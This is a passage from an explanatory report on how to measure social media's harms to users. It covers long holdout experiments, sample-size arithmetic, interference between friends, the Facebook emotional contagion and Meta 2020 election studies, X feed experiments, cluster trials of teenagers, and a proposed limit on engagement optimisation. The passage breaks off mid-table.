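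This design is the hardest to maintain because engineers have to keep an old version of the entire app running. People in the holdout also go without improvements that might have helped them.

A holdout also measures only what has changed since it began. If an app was already disrupting sleep in January, both groups will sleep badly, and a comparison in December will show only what the year's updates added. A good result doesn't prove that the platform is safe. Starting a new holdout every year could let a slow decline go undetected. Updates that worsened depression scores by 0.01 standard deviations a year might pass every annual test and still add up to 0.1 after a decade.

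Trials in which people stop using social media compare use with non-use, but according to *Notes on Randomized Controlled Trials for Studying Social Media Harms* (2026), they typically last one to three weeks and involve people who have used social media for years. Many people worry about harm that would build up over several years after someone first joined, and a few weeks away might not undo it.

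### The Better Feeds proposals

*Better Feeds* (Moehring, Cooper et al., 2025) recommends making long holdouts compulsory. A 16-member working group of the Knight-Georgetown Institute, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, wrote the report. The group included Lubin and three of his co-authors on the abatement proposal, so the report develops the same idea rather than giving it independent support.

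Platforms would run holdouts of at least 12 months continuously and start a new one each year, with the product frozen as it stood on the first day. They would publish the combined results without identifying anyone, and an independent third party would audit the experiment annually. At a minimum, the company would report:

- the share of each group still using the platform daily at intervals such as one, six and twelve months
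- what users say about their good and bad experiences
- broader measures of harm or benefit, such as wellbeing or conflict

The working group points out that companies have run similar experiments voluntarily. Meta withheld advertisements from some users for years, Twitter did the same with personalised feeds, and both shared results.

Moehring and colleagues expect publication to change what companies aim for. A company would want to show that people who received its updates were more satisfied than those who did not, and it could do so without revealing the updates themselves. This is plausible for satisfaction, but retention is ambiguous because people who feel unable to stop using an app also stay. The working group would also let each platform define its own broader measures of harm, preferably by drawing on measures that outside researchers have validated. That gives companies more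 discretion than Lubin and Gilbert would allow.

A company could also make its new product look better by neglecting the old one. Recommender systems need regular retraining on recent behaviour, and without it the holdout's feed would become stale. Auditors would therefore need to inspect the systems that serve both groups, and check that the holdout resembles the wider user base. But retraining changes the supposedly frozen product, especially if the new data comes from people using the updated version. Sigerson and colleagues list products that change in this way among the unsolved problems of long experiments.

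Both proposals allow exceptions for safety. Lubin and colleagues would exempt any change that it would be unethical to withhold. Moehring and colleagues would exempt only changes designed to reduce direct and immediate harm, such as suicidal thoughts, and only if they did not increase engagement or revenue. Users in the holdout would receive exempted changes like everyone else, so the holdout could not show whether those changes worked. Instagram could measure the effects of its well-being teams' changes only because it had withheld them from some users.

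### How long a test should run

Most industry tests last two weeks or less, so their results can be misleading. In a nine-day test on WeChat, the Chinese messaging app, a new search ranking produced a clear improvement for the first four days. The effect then fell until it was indistinguishable from zero, according to *Enhancing External Validity of Experiments with Ongoing Sampling* (2025). The test had 333,870 participants, so a small sample does not explain the early result.

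The experts whom Sigerson and colleagues consulted nevertheless thought it rare for an effect to change direction over time. In an analysis of 200 Netflix tests, the decision to launch would have been the same after two weeks as after two months in 95 per cent of cases. The exceptions tend to involve the quality of content, which matters a great deal for a test of harm:

| Change | Early result | Later result |
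|---|---|---|
| Facebook removed some quality controls, including ones against clickbait | Post views up about 0.4% after a month | Users less active after two years |
| YouTube ranked "trashy" or tabloid-style videos lower | Watch time down 0.5% after three weeks | Watch time higher than in the holdout after three months |
| Facebook sent only the more relevant notifications | Time spent fell at first | Time spent higher after a year |

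A company that looked only at the early results would have had a commercial reason to abandon its quality controls. But these outcomes all measure use, and wellbeing may change differently over time. Companies also usually stop tests that are going badly, so they have less long-run evidence about harmful changes than about beneficial ones.

A ranking change on social media takes about a month to have half its eventual effect on daily use. If a harm grew along a smooth curve at the same rate, a test would capture about 29 per cent of it after half a month and 98 per cent after six months. Sigerson and colleagues conclude that nothing fully replaces a well-run long experiment, though few platforms have run many.

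### How many answers a test needs

Even without any effect, the averages of two random groups will differ slightly by chance. If n people answer in each group, the typical size of this chance difference (its standard error) is √(2/n) standard deviations. Researchers usually want an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real effect at the 5 per cent significance level. For that, the effect has to be about 2.8 times the standard error. Rearranging gives the number of answers needed in each group:

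n = 15.7 ÷ (effect in standard deviations)²

*All about sample-size calculations for A/B testing* (2023) gives the same formula with the 15.7 rounded up to 16. Because the effect is squared, halving it quadruples the number of answers required. The last column here assumes that 2 per cent of the people invited to take a survey do so:

| Effect (standard deviations) | Answers per group | Invitations per group |
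|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 1,570 | 78,500 |
| 0.05 | 6,280 | 314,000 |
| 0.02 | 39,200 | 1.96 million |
| 0.01 | 157,000 | 7.85 million |

On a questionnaire with a standard deviation of five points, an effect of 0.02 standard deviations is a tenth of a point. No individual would notice it, but a platform with hundreds of millions of users can survey enough of them to detect it. Effects on illness are much harder to detect. An effect of 0.002, as in the earlier example of a harm that shrinks at each stage, would require about 3.9 million answers per group.

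A short test makes the problem worse. If only 29 per cent of an effect has appeared by the time of the survey, evaluators need almost 12 times as many answers to detect it as they would need for the full effect.

Evaluators can reduce the number of participants they need by surveying the same people before and after the change. Much of the variation in depression scores comes from lasting differences between people, and evaluators can use the first survey to subtract some of it. If the two sets of answers have a correlation of 0.7, adjusting for the first set roughly halves the required sample.

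*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) used repeated surveys in an experiment run without the platforms' help. Volunteers installed a browser extension that changed their feeds on Facebook, Reddit and X during and after the 2024 US election campaign. Across five alternative rankings, hostility between supporters of rival parties fell by an average of 0.03 standard deviations over six months. Detecting an effect that small would take about 17,400 answers per group under the simple formula, but only 3,739 people in total answered the final survey. Comparing each person's answers with their earlier ones made the estimate more precise. Significant effects found in small studies tend to be overestimates, so the true reduction may be smaller.

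### Measuring a small subgroup

Suppose evaluators want to detect an effect of 0.02 among the heaviest 1 per cent of users, and 2 per cent of those invited answer. They still need 39,200 answers in each group, so they must invite 1.96 million heavy users per group. If they invited users at random, they would have to invite 196 million people per group to reach that many heavy users.

A more realistic holdout of one million people would contain 10,000 heavy users and produce about 200 answers. With a comparison group of the same size, those answers could reliably detect only an effect of 0.28 or more. Data that the app records automatically, such as late-night use, covers all 10,000 heavy users, so the same holdout could detect an effect as small as about 0.04.

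Oversampling means including more people from a small subgroup than random sampling would. Inviting only heavy users would reduce the number of invitations from 196 million to 1.96 million per group. To calculate an average for the whole platform, evaluators have to give these users less weight.

The number of heavy users limits how much oversampling can help, however. A platform with 100 million users has only a million in its top 1 per cent. Even if it put half of them in the holdout and surveyed the whole million, it would receive about 10,000 answers per group and could detect an effect of about 0.04. At that point, raising the response rate with payments or reminders would help more.

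The method that Lubin and Gilbert suggest for groups that remain too small, which borrows data from similar groups, is multilevel regression with poststratification. In the regression step, less precise results get less weight. Suppose 200 heavy users in each arm of a test show an effect of 0.20, with a standard error of 0.10, while similar groups suggest an effect of 0.02. If true effects usually vary between such groups by about 0.05, the model gives the heavy users' own result a weight of 20 per cent:

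0.2 × 0.20 + 0.8 × 0.02 = 0.056

Poststratification then weights the groups by their real shares of the population. If the effect is 0.05 on daily users and 0.01 on occasional ones, a survey with equal numbers of each gives an average of 0.03. If only a fifth of the platform's users use it daily, the correct average is 0.018.

The method produces steadier estimates, but it pulls the estimates for unusual groups towards the average. If the true effect on the heavy users were 0.20, the model's estimate would be less than half of that. Evaluators should also publish the result from the group's data alone, and treat a large gap between the two estimates as a reason to collect more data.

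Lubin and Gilbert don't expect their scheme to work directly for people drawn to violent extremism, many of whom would refuse to take part in research. They would leave the most extreme cases to content moderation.

### Who answers and who leaves

A low response rate doesn't bias a comparison if the same kinds of people answer in both groups, but even a small imbalance can look like a real effect. Suppose a million people in each group receive a depression questionnaire. In the holdout, 20,000 answer, with an average score of 5. The updated app sends better reminders, so another 1,000 people answer in that group, with an average score of 7. The updated group's average rises to about 5.1 even though nobody's mood has changed. If the standard deviation is five points, the apparent effect is 0.019 standard deviations, almost exactly the size the evaluators were looking for.

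Inviting more people would only make the false result look more certain. Evaluators can compare response rates, check whether respondents in the different groups were similar before the test, and make an extra effort to reach a random sample of those who did not answer. Stray and colleagues lost many participants this way. Of the 17,095 people who installed their extension, 9,386 kept it for a week and completed at least one survey. The researchers found no significant sign that people had dropped out differently between groups, which is reassuring, but such a check can miss a small imbalance, and the effect they were measuring was also small.

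People can leave a holdout in two ways. Some stop using the platform, perhaps because the old version annoys them. Unless evaluators keep counting them, the holdout will gradually be left with people who don't mind the old version. Others stay on the platform but get the new version, for instance by opening a second account. If a fifth of the holdout does this, the measured effect shrinks by about a fifth, and evaluators need 56 per cent more answers to detect it. Contact between held-out users and everyone else can shrink the measured effect further. *Network Experiments with Edge Treatments and Node Outcomes* (2026) offers a statistical correction for this form of interference.

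Short tests miss people who rarely open the app. Someone who logs in once a month may not appear in a one-week test, so the results mostly reflect frequent users.

### Testing many outcomes at once

Checking more outcomes, like checking more groups, produces more false alarms. A company that checked ten outcomes in eight groups every quarter would make 320 comparisons a year. At the 5 per cent significance level, it could expect 16 false alarms a year from a harmless product.

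The simplest correction is to divide the significance level by the number of outcomes. For ten outcomes, each result would have to meet a level of 0.5 per cent instead of 5. Detecting an effect of 0.02 would then take about 66,600 answers per group rather than 39,200. A company might welcome the correction without the extra answers, because its test would be more likely to miss real harms.

A better approach is to name a few main outcomes before the test and check any other apparent effects in a new one. Stray and colleagues registered ten main outcomes in advance. They found significant effects on three: partisan hostility, time spent on the platforms, and positive experiences, which became slightly less common. If the new rankings had affected nothing and the outcomes were independent, the chance of three or more significant results would have been about 1 per cent. Reporting all ten outcomes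 also makes it harder to present the experiment as a simple success, because the researchers found no effect on wellbeing and a small drop in positive experiences.

### The Facebook emotional contagion study

The best-known dispute over experiments on users is about the study, mentioned earlier, in which researchers filtered positive or negative posts out of people's feeds. Adam Kramer of Facebook designed it with Jamie Guillory and Jeffrey Hancock of Cornell University, and Facebook ran it on 689,003 people from 11 to 18 January 2012.

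Software identified the posts by their positive or negative words. Each time a person loaded the feed, each of these posts had a 10 to 90 per cent chance of being left out, depending on the person's user ID. The people who lost positive posts and those who lost negative posts each had a comparison group, which lost a similar proportion of posts at random. The researchers needed these comparison groups to separate the effect of less emotion from the effect of fewer posts. The hidden posts stayed visible on friends' own pages. Software counted the emotional words so that the researchers did not read anyone's text.

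Among people who saw fewer positive posts, the share of positive words in their own updates fell by 0.1 percentage points, or one word in a thousand. Among those who saw fewer negative posts, the share of negative words fell by 0.07 points. Both effects were about 0.02 standard deviations. Roughly 155,000 people in each condition posted during the week, enough to detect effects half that size. The study could not establish that anyone felt different, because people may just have matched their friends' tone.

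The reaction after the paper's publication in June 2014 was far out of proportion to the size of the effect. According to *Emotional Contagion*, part of the social research textbook *Bit by Bit*, critics objected that users had agreed only to Facebook's standard terms and that no outside body had meaningfully reviewed the study's ethics. The paper had described acceptance of Facebook's data policy as informed consent. Cornell's review board had decided that the project fell outside its rules because Facebook had conducted the experiment for internal purposes.

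The journal's editor-in-chief, Verma, responded the following month in *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction*. He wrote that Facebook, as a private company, had no obligation to follow the federal rules on human research. He stood by the decision to publish but was concerned that Facebook might not have fully respected the principles of informed consent and the right to opt out.

Facebook could have hidden the same posts from all its users without asking anyone, as companies do whenever they change a ranking formula. Forbidding the experiment would not have prevented that and would have left the effect unknown. But the critics had reason to object, because the researchers deliberately tried to alter what people expressed without giving them a chance to refuse.

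### Consent and privacy

A holdout is easier to defend because it delays changes that the company intends to make anyway. But adding a depression questionnaire means collecting sensitive information, often from minors, on behalf of a company that profits from personal data.

Lubin and Gilbert propose telling users in advance that they are contributing to evaluations meant only to improve the system, without saying what each test is about. Raw data would stay on the company's systems, and only people working on a particular evaluation could see it. Outside researchers would analyse it and publish results for whole groups. If they had to release detailed data, they would use differential privacy, which adds enough random noise to hide whether any one person was included. The noise would distort estimates most for small groups, where they are already least reliable.

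Lubin and Gilbert compare the arrangement to a drug trial. Both use random assignment and independent analysis, but people in a drug trial normally agree to take part, while notice alone doesn't let users decline. They leave open whether a university-style ethics board, or something equivalent, should review the tests.

Lubin and colleagues would ask for consent in surveys that outside researchers run, but they say individual consent may be impossible for experiments inside a platform. A court would have to accept the way companies already experiment, even though universities may impose stricter rules on their own researchers. The outside experts would see only combined results, except that they could audit individual records to check that the company had defined its groups and collected its data correctly. Lubin and colleagues acknowledge that the ethics of such experiments need more work.

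Stray and colleagues obtained informed consent and approval from Berkeley's ethics board, which shows that a six-month experiment on ranking can meet academic standards. But obtaining consent made the sample less representative. Market research firms recruited the participants, all of whom used social media on desktop computers, and 62 per cent were Democrats or leaned Democratic.

Combining results and limiting access protect people's privacy, but people could still object that someone experimented on them without permission. An outside board with the power to stop a test would partly address that objection. It could allow ordinary holdouts with clear notice and a way to opt out, but require explicit consent, from a parent for children, before researchers introduced anything they suspected was harmful. Opting out would make the sample slightly less representative, but the comparison between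 the remaining people would still be fair if people opted out before the company assigned groups.

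## What experiments on individuals cannot show about a society

A company could run a year-long holdout, get nearly everyone to answer the survey, and still underestimate what its product does to a society. In a drug trial, one patient's pill rarely affects another patient's health, but people on a social network affect each other constantly. Bak-Coleman and colleagues, who revised their paper on actionable social media research in 2026, describe four problems that result. Some outcomes belong to a group and are not the sum of what happens to its members. Some effects persist after their cause has gone. Some look different after a week than after a year. Users also interfere with each other's results.

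### Votes that spread through friends

Before the 2010 US congressional elections, researchers working with Facebook randomised messages that encouraged 61 million users to vote. They matched 6 million of these users to public voting records. *Social influence and political mobilization* (Jones, Bond and colleagues, 2017) reports that the message led directly to about 60,000 extra votes. The researchers found another 280,000 extra votes by comparing the friends of people who received the message with the friends of people who did not. Only close friends were affected, meaning those who interacted often on Facebook and probably knew each other in person.

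A trial that looked only at the recipients would have missed 82 per cent of the 340,000 votes. A simple model shows why, if direct effects and effects through friends add together:

measured difference = D + F × (t − c)

A message can affect people directly and through friends who also receive it. If a computer randomly assigns individuals to receive the message, people in the treatment and comparison groups have about the same share of friends who received it, so comparing the groups measures only the direct effect. Giving the message to everyone would produce that effect plus the effect of having all one's friends receive it.

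Holdouts have the same weakness. An update might keep a teenager up for one extra minute by itself, and for another nine because friends who have the update are still sending messages. Teenagers in a small holdout don't get the update, but their friends do, so they still lose nine minutes of sleep. The holdout would show a loss of one minute instead of ten.

Interference can also expose one group to the treatment meant for another. A user with a chronological feed still sees posts that friends have shared, and the friends may have found those posts through the algorithm.

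A company can estimate effects that spread between friends if it has detailed data about who is connected to whom. Some outcomes are harder to measure because everyone experiences them together. Bak-Coleman and colleagues cite research that found a 23 per cent increase in incivility among US politicians on social media, partly because uncivil posts earned them more approval. Politicians respond to their whole audience, so users in a holdout group would see the same ruder politicians as everyone else, and no comparison between users could detect the change.

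### Effects that persist or take time

Bak-Coleman and colleagues imagine testing Duolingo, a language-learning app, by asking long-time users to stop for a week. They would speak the language almost as well afterward as before, but that wouldn't show that the app had taught them nothing. This is an example of hysteresis, in which an effect persists after its cause is removed. Similarly, a week away from a social platform may not undo five years of learning there to dislike one's body or to distrust supporters of another party.

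A short test can suggest the opposite of the long-term effect. Smokers who quit for two weeks tend to become irritable and gain weight, while the large health benefits come much later. Bak-Coleman and colleagues write that the reasoning common in short social media trials would make smoking look like a safe way to stay slim and calm. Recommendations are also hard to study because they change along with the user. YouTube infers what a person likes from what they watch, the person comes to like more of what it recommends, and it updates its inference. A measurement on a single day can't separate the tastes people already had from those they acquired on the platform.

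These problems usually make effects look smaller than they are, but they can also make them look larger. If a new feature moves its users' posts up other people's feeds, it pushes the comparison group's posts down, so the gap between the groups is larger than the effect would be if everyone had the feature.

### The Meta 2020 election studies

The largest experiments on feeds and politics came from a partnership between Meta and outside academics during the 2020 US presidential election. Iyer (2023), in *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*, sets out the designs side by side. Researchers advertised the project to 14.6 million Facebook users, and 1.3 per cent of those who saw the invitation agreed to take part. Computers assigned them individually to one of several changes:

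| Change | Length | What happened on Facebook | Effect on polarisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newest posts first, without algorithmic ranking | 3 months | Untrustworthy sources up by more than two-thirds, uncivil content down by almost half | None detected |
| No reshared posts | 3 months | Less political news | None detected |
| Fewer posts from like-minded sources | 3 months | Share of such posts 36.2%, against 53.7% in the comparison group | None detected |
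| Account deactivated | 6 weeks | No use | None detected |

The experiment on like-minded sources gives the most precise results. In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) divided 23,377 participants into two groups. For the treatment group, they ranked posts lower if they came from friends, pages or groups that shared the user's political leaning. On a typical day, people in this group saw 92 posts from like-minded sources, compared with 143 in the comparison group. None of the eight kinds of political attitude measured, which included dislike of the other party and belief in false claims, changed detectably. The researchers could rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more, and found no significant effect in any of 272 checks on subgroups.

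Nyhan and colleagues acknowledged limits to this result. They reduced people's exposure because increasing it might have done harm, but increasing it might not have had the opposite effect. Their design also couldn't measure how years of earlier Facebook use had affected people's views. Bak-Coleman and colleagues add that interference probably weakened the treatment, because the posts available to each participant depended on what friends had shared, and nearly all those friends still had the ordinary algorithm.

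The academics received no money from Meta, and Meta could not block publication. Michael Wagner, a professor the project had asked to serve as an independent observer, called the studies "rigorous, carefully checked, transparent, ethical, and path-breaking". He also said that Meta had set the agenda in ways that reduced the researchers' independence.

### The emergency changes

A dispute later arose over the ordinary feed with which the chronological feed had been compared. After the election, Meta made emergency "break-glass" changes to the ordinary feed's ranking to limit false claims of voter fraud. *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues, 2024) counts 63 such changes during the experiment, none of which the published study had reported.

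The original study found that the share of untrustworthy content was 40.9 per cent lower in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one. Using a separate Meta dataset, Bagchi and colleagues found that the share of news views that went to untrustworthy outlets fell by about 24 per cent from election day until early March 2021. If a fall of that size had applied throughout the experiment, and only to the algorithmic feed, the gap between the feeds under Meta's usual ranking would have been about 22 per cent.

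That calculation probably exaggerates the problem, because the experiment had been running for almost six weeks before election day. The two studies also defined untrustworthy content differently, and Bagchi and colleagues note that a surge in misinformation around the election could have inflated their estimate of the fall. The criticism weakens the claim that Facebook's algorithm normally protects people from untrustworthy news more than it weakens the finding on polarisation, although that finding also rests on a comparison with a feed that Meta was temporarily making safer.

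The academics had registered their analysis plan in advance, but Meta didn't have to register changes to its product. The public still doesn't know exactly when most of the 63 changes took effect or what each one did. An auditor of a holdout would need a dated log of changes to both versions of the app. Without one, a company could improve its results by behaving well during the test.

### Reranking hostile posts on X

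Researchers can also change feeds without a platform's help, as Stray and colleagues did with their browser extension. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024), later published in Science, used the same method on X in the summer of 2024. The extension sent each participant's feed to a language model, which checked political posts for eight features, such as hostility to the other party and support for undemocratic practices, and flagged those with at least four.

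After three days of ordinary use, the extension changed some people's feeds for a week. In one experiment, with 727 participants, it moved flagged posts far down the treatment group's feeds, which cut exposure to them by 91 per cent. In a parallel experiment, with 529 participants, it added more flagged posts to the treatment group's feeds. All participants rated their feelings towards the other party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Seeing fewer hostile posts made people 2.1 degrees warmer than their comparison group, and seeing more made them 2.5 degrees colder. Each shift was about as large as three years of change in American party hostility. Most participants did not notice that the extension had affected their feeds, so they were probably not just giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

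These effects are larger than those in Meta's experiment, and Bak-Coleman and colleagues suggest that interference may have mattered less. The extension acted directly on hostile posts, however they reached the feed. Meta's experiment moved posts according to who shared them, so it also moved a great many harmless ones.

The evidence is still limited. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the warming effect runs from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees, so the true effect could be close to zero. The final survey came the day after the experiment ended, too soon to show whether the change lasted. Effects on anger and sadness appeared in short surveys inside the feed but not in the final survey.

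### Switching X's algorithm on and off

An experiment on X in 2023 gives the clearest evidence that adding and removing an algorithm can have different effects. At the time, users could choose between an algorithmic feed and a chronological feed of accounts they followed. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*, asked 4,965 active American users which one they normally used, then paid them to spend about seven weeks on one chosen at random. Some people therefore switched the algorithm on, some switched it off, and the rest stayed where they were. The effects, in standard deviations, were:

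| Outcome | Switching it on | Switching it off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | +0.14 | −0.06 |
| Conservative policy priorities | +0.11 | +0.04 |
| Belief that investigating Donald Trump was unacceptable | +0.08 | 0.00 |
| Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine | +0.12 | +0.01 |
| All these political attitudes combined | +0.12 | +0.02 |
| Partisanship and hostility between parties | 0.00 | 0.00 |

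All the effects of switching the algorithmic feed on were statistically significant except the one on partisanship and hostility, but none of the effects of switching it off were significant. About three times as many people started on the algorithmic feed as on the chronological one, so a lack of data doesn't explain why switching off had no significant effect. If switching off had undone the shift in attitudes, the combined measure should have fallen by about 0.12, and the results are precise enough to rule out a fall that large.

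Meta's experiment with chronological feeds could have missed an effect of its algorithm, because people who switch an algorithm off still follow the accounts it led them to, and a chronological feed keeps showing them the same kind of post. X's algorithm showed more posts by conservative activists and fewer from news organisations. Among people who switched it on, 11.7 per cent followed at least one conservative account by the end of the experiment, compared with 8.0 per cent of those who stayed on the chronological feed.

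However, participants had chosen their original feeds. Those on the chronological feed were older, more likely to be white and more likely to have been to college. Gauthier and colleagues adjusted for these differences and found the same pattern, but they couldn't rule out differences in personality, since people who deliberately choose a chronological feed might react more strongly to an algorithm than people who accept the default. The experiment also covered one platform, under one owner, in one summer. It found no significant effect on wellbeing.

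### What a null result leaves open

A product may still have caused harm during the period a holdout covers, even if the holdout finds no difference. That result shows that the updates had little direct effect on the people who received them when nearly everyone they knew had the updates too. It provides little evidence about whether politicians and other prominent users changed how they behave. Lubin and Gilbert's limits depend on proof of harm, so errors that shrink measured effects towards zero favour the company.

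A holdout that finds harm is more informative than one that finds none. Holdouts usually underestimate effects, so the effect on the whole platform is likely to be at least as large as the measured one, unless the feature benefits its users at other people's expense.

How reassuring a null result is also depends on the outcome being measured. A null result for sleep is fairly reassuring, because whether autoplay keeps someone awake depends mainly on that person's own phone. It is much less reassuring for polarisation, which is a relationship between groups. A teenager's mood falls somewhere in between, since part of it depends on what friends are doing. This is another reason for Lubin and Gilbert to start with health.

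Bak-Coleman and colleagues also accept that an individual trial can provide exactly the right evidence for an individual decision. Someone thinking of giving up Instagram for a month would do so while their friends stayed on it, as the trial participants did.

### Are the effects simply small?

Many researchers think experiments find small effects simply because social media has little influence on most people's politics. Nyhan and colleagues point out that political posts made up only 6.9 per cent of what the median American Facebook user saw, and news 6.7 per cent. Even a large change to the feed therefore changes only a small part of what a person reads, watches and hears. People are also hard to persuade, particularly during a presidential campaign. *The limited effects of social media use on misperceptions* (2026) places such findings in a long tradition of research on "minimal effects"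 of the media, and cites a 2016 study that followed American adults over time and found no clear link between Facebook use and false political beliefs.

Effects on wellbeing are modest too. *Facebook increases political knowledge, reduces well-being* (Arceneaux, Foucault and colleagues, 2024) combined its own French experiment with earlier ones in which people deactivated Facebook. On average, leaving Facebook improved wellbeing by 0.05 standard deviations.

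This view has an important advantage over the argument from bias, which can be used to explain away any null result. Bak-Coleman and colleagues give good reasons to expect underestimates but don't calculate how large they are for polarisation. In the voting experiment, including the effect on friends multiplied the estimate by 5.7, but the total was still only about one extra vote for every 180 users. In the experiment on like-minded sources, seven of the eight main estimates were within 0.03 standard deviations of zero. Nobody knows whether the same multiplier applies to political attitudes. If it did, an effect of 0.03 would become 0.17, which would matter across a country but would not make Facebook the main cause of its divisions.

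Nyhan and colleagues also found no sign that the effect depended on how long people had been on Facebook. If years of use had fixed people's opinions, newer users might have responded more. But the test was exploratory, and few American adults were new to Facebook in 2020.

The experiment on X is harder to reconcile with the simple view, because people who switched the algorithm on changed their opinions, while people who switched it off did not. The Meta studies are therefore strong evidence that showing people fewer like-minded posts for three months would not noticeably reduce polarisation, but much weaker evidence on whether Facebook helped to cause it over the previous 15 years. That effect may well be small, but nobody can establish its size by taking features away from long-time users one at a time.

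### Randomising groups of friends

Researchers can reduce interference through cluster randomisation, which assigns whole groups of connected people to the same condition. They divide a network into clusters with many ties inside and few between them, then introduce the change in only some of the clusters.

The voting figures show how much this could help. Suppose 90 per cent of each person's friends are in the same cluster and researchers treat half the clusters. In a treated cluster, 95 per cent of a person's friends get the message, because half of the other 10 per cent live in other treated clusters. In an untreated cluster, 5 per cent of a person's friends get it. Comparing treated and untreated clusters captures the direct effect and 90 per cent of the effect through friends, or 312,000 of the 340,000 votes. If only half of each person's friends were in the same cluster, the comparison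 would capture 200,000 votes.

According to Bak-Coleman and colleagues, technology companies have long randomised groups of users, rather than individuals, in their own product tests. The Meta election studies randomised individuals, but other researchers have randomised communities on Reddit and whole municipalities.

In Britain, Amy Orben and Dan Lewer of the Born in Bradford research project are now leading a trial of this kind on teenagers, called IRL ("in real life"). The Bradford Institute for Health Research's *Bradford will be the site of the world’s first major trial* describes the design. The researchers will recruit pupils in school years 8 to 10, aged 12 to 15, and randomise entire year groups. For six weeks, pupils in the treatment group will use an app that limits social media to a daily budget, such as one hour, and blocks it at night, for example from 9 pm to 7 am. The main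 outcome is a questionnaire score for anxiety, according to the trial's ISRCTN registry entry, *The In Real Life (IRL) Trial*.

More than 200 pupils at one school joined the initial phase, and the researchers planned to include about 4,000 in the main trial later in 2026, according to a BBC report, *I only talk to my friends on my phone*. The project runs until April 2028 and had published no results by early December 2026.

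Cluster trials need more people. Pupils in the same year group share teachers, exams and arguments, so their answers resemble each other and each extra pupil adds less information. The required sample grows by this factor:

1 + (m − 1) × r

Here m is the number of people per cluster and r is the correlation between the answers of two people in the same cluster. With 150 pupils per year group and a correlation of 0.02, the factor is about 4. A trial of 4,000 pupils would then be as informative as one of about 1,000 unconnected pupils, and could reliably detect an effect of about 0.18 standard deviations. Adjusting for each pupil's earlier answers would allow it to detect smaller effects. But if limiting social media helped teenagers only as much as leaving Facebook helped adults, the trial could easily miss the effect. The researchers have some reason to hope for a larger effect, because the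 pupils' friends will be cutting back at the same time.

The trial will also not remove all interference, since teenagers have friends in other years and schools. It tests the effect of using social media less overall, so it can't show which app features do harm.

In a British government study, researchers assigned 13-to-17-year-olds to one of three restrictions for a month: 15 minutes a day on each platform, no use between 9 pm and 7 am, or removing the apps, according to the Chinese-language newspaper Sing Tao Daily (星島日報, 2026). The teenagers' sleep, concentration and family life reportedly improved. But people who know they are in such a study may expect to feel better, and a month is too short to show whether the benefits last.

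The government then announced restrictions on social media for under-16s. If these take effect during the Bradford trial, use will fall in both groups and the difference between them will shrink, much as Meta's emergency changes altered its comparison group.

### Independent surveys

Surveys of a whole population include effects that spread through friends, because they measure how people are doing in the world as it is. The Neely Center's index uses questions that companies had used in their own research. Lubin and colleagues report that its findings fit other evidence. The survey shows that X users often encounter harmful content, as studies by non-profit organisations had found. Nextdoor's poor results match analyses from inside and outside the company, and gave employees there figures to use when arguing for changes.

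A raw ranking of platforms can mislead, because a platform with younger or more political users might have worse results whatever its design. Researchers can partly correct for this by comparing what the same person says about two platforms. Repeating the survey helps more. If bad experiences fell from 20 to 14 per cent on a platform that changed its design, and from 20 to 18 per cent on similar platforms that didn't, the design change would account for about four points of the six-point fall. This assumes that the platforms would otherwise have followed the same trend, and that the most troublesome users didn't move from one to another.

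Without such a comparison, a trend is hard to explain. The Youth Endowment Fund's *Violence and social media* (2026) surveyed nearly 10,000 teenagers aged 13 to 17 in England and Wales. The share who had seen violent content on social media fell from 70 per cent in 2025 to 61 per cent in 2026, and the share for sexually violent content fell from 25 to 19 per cent. Platforms may have removed more of this content, teenagers may have changed apps, or there may have been less violence to film. Lubin and colleagues say that work is under way in several countries, including on Britain's online experience tracker, to follow negative experiences across platforms over many years.

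### Combining methods

Different methods depend on different assumptions. Experiments on individuals rely on the assumption that people don't affect each other, while comparisons of platforms over time rely on the assumption that the platforms would have followed similar trends without the change being studied. If both methods show the same harm, a single mistaken assumption is less likely to explain the result.

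Facebook opened to American colleges one after another, and economists used the staggered launch to study students' mental health, which worsened after Facebook arrived. The study largely avoids interference because whole campuses joined at about the same time, and it largely avoids hysteresis because the students had not used Facebook before. But Facebook did not choose the order of the colleges at random, and the site had no algorithmic feed in 2004. Deactivation experiments use random assignment and test a modern version of Facebook, but their participants are long-time users whose friends stay on the site. The two approaches have almost opposite weaknesses, and both suggest that Facebook makes people slightly less happy.

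Mathematical models can connect small experiments to large outcomes. For example, Twitter's crowd-sourced fact-checks reduced engagement with a post but not its total spread. Researchers put the reduction in sharing into a model of how posts spread, similar to models of infectious disease, and fitted it to data from the 2020 election. The model correctly predicted that fact-checks would hardly change how many people saw misinformation. The individual-level result had exaggerated the benefit of fact-checks, which a regulator would want to know before accepting them as a solution.

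Researchers will also be able to combine evidence from Britain's under-16 social media restrictions with results from the Bradford trial. They will use two decades of data to study the restrictions' effect on young people's health and wellbeing, according to Manchester Metropolitan University's *Impact of under-16 social media restrictions on children’s mental health to be explored* (2026). A national rule applies to friends together, so interference matters less than in a trial of individuals. But no randomly chosen group of British teenagers will be exempt, and other changes at the same time could affect the result. The Bradford trial has random assignment but lasts only six weeks. If anxiety falls in both studies, together they will make a much stronger case that social media was contributing to it than either could alone. Researchers will be able to compare the sizes of the two effects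 only if both studies measure anxiety in the same way.

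## Deciding when to intervene and what to do

A holdout lets evaluators estimate, with a margin of error, how much a product has worsened some outcome. Somebody still has to decide whether the result is bad enough to act on and what the company should change.

### A limit on optimisation

Lubin and Gilbert would add a second feedback loop to the one that tunes a feed for engagement. The company would also calculate a harm index and use it to limit that tuning. They describe this in words and diagrams, but it amounts to a constrained optimisation problem:

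choose x to maximise E(x), subject to H(x, g) − H(x₀, g) ≤ m for every protected group g

- x is a possible version of the product.
- E(x) is the engagement that version produces.
- g is a group that the rule protects, such as girls aged 13 to 15.
- H(x, g) is the group's average score on the harm index when its members use version x. A higher score is worse.
- x₀ is the last version that evaluators tested.
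- m is the harm margin, the largest worsening the rule tolerates.

Suppose the margin is 0.02 standard deviations and a company is choosing between three new versions:

| Version | Change in engagement | Worsening of harm index |
|---|---|---|
| A | +1% | 0.00 |
| B | +3% | 0.01 |
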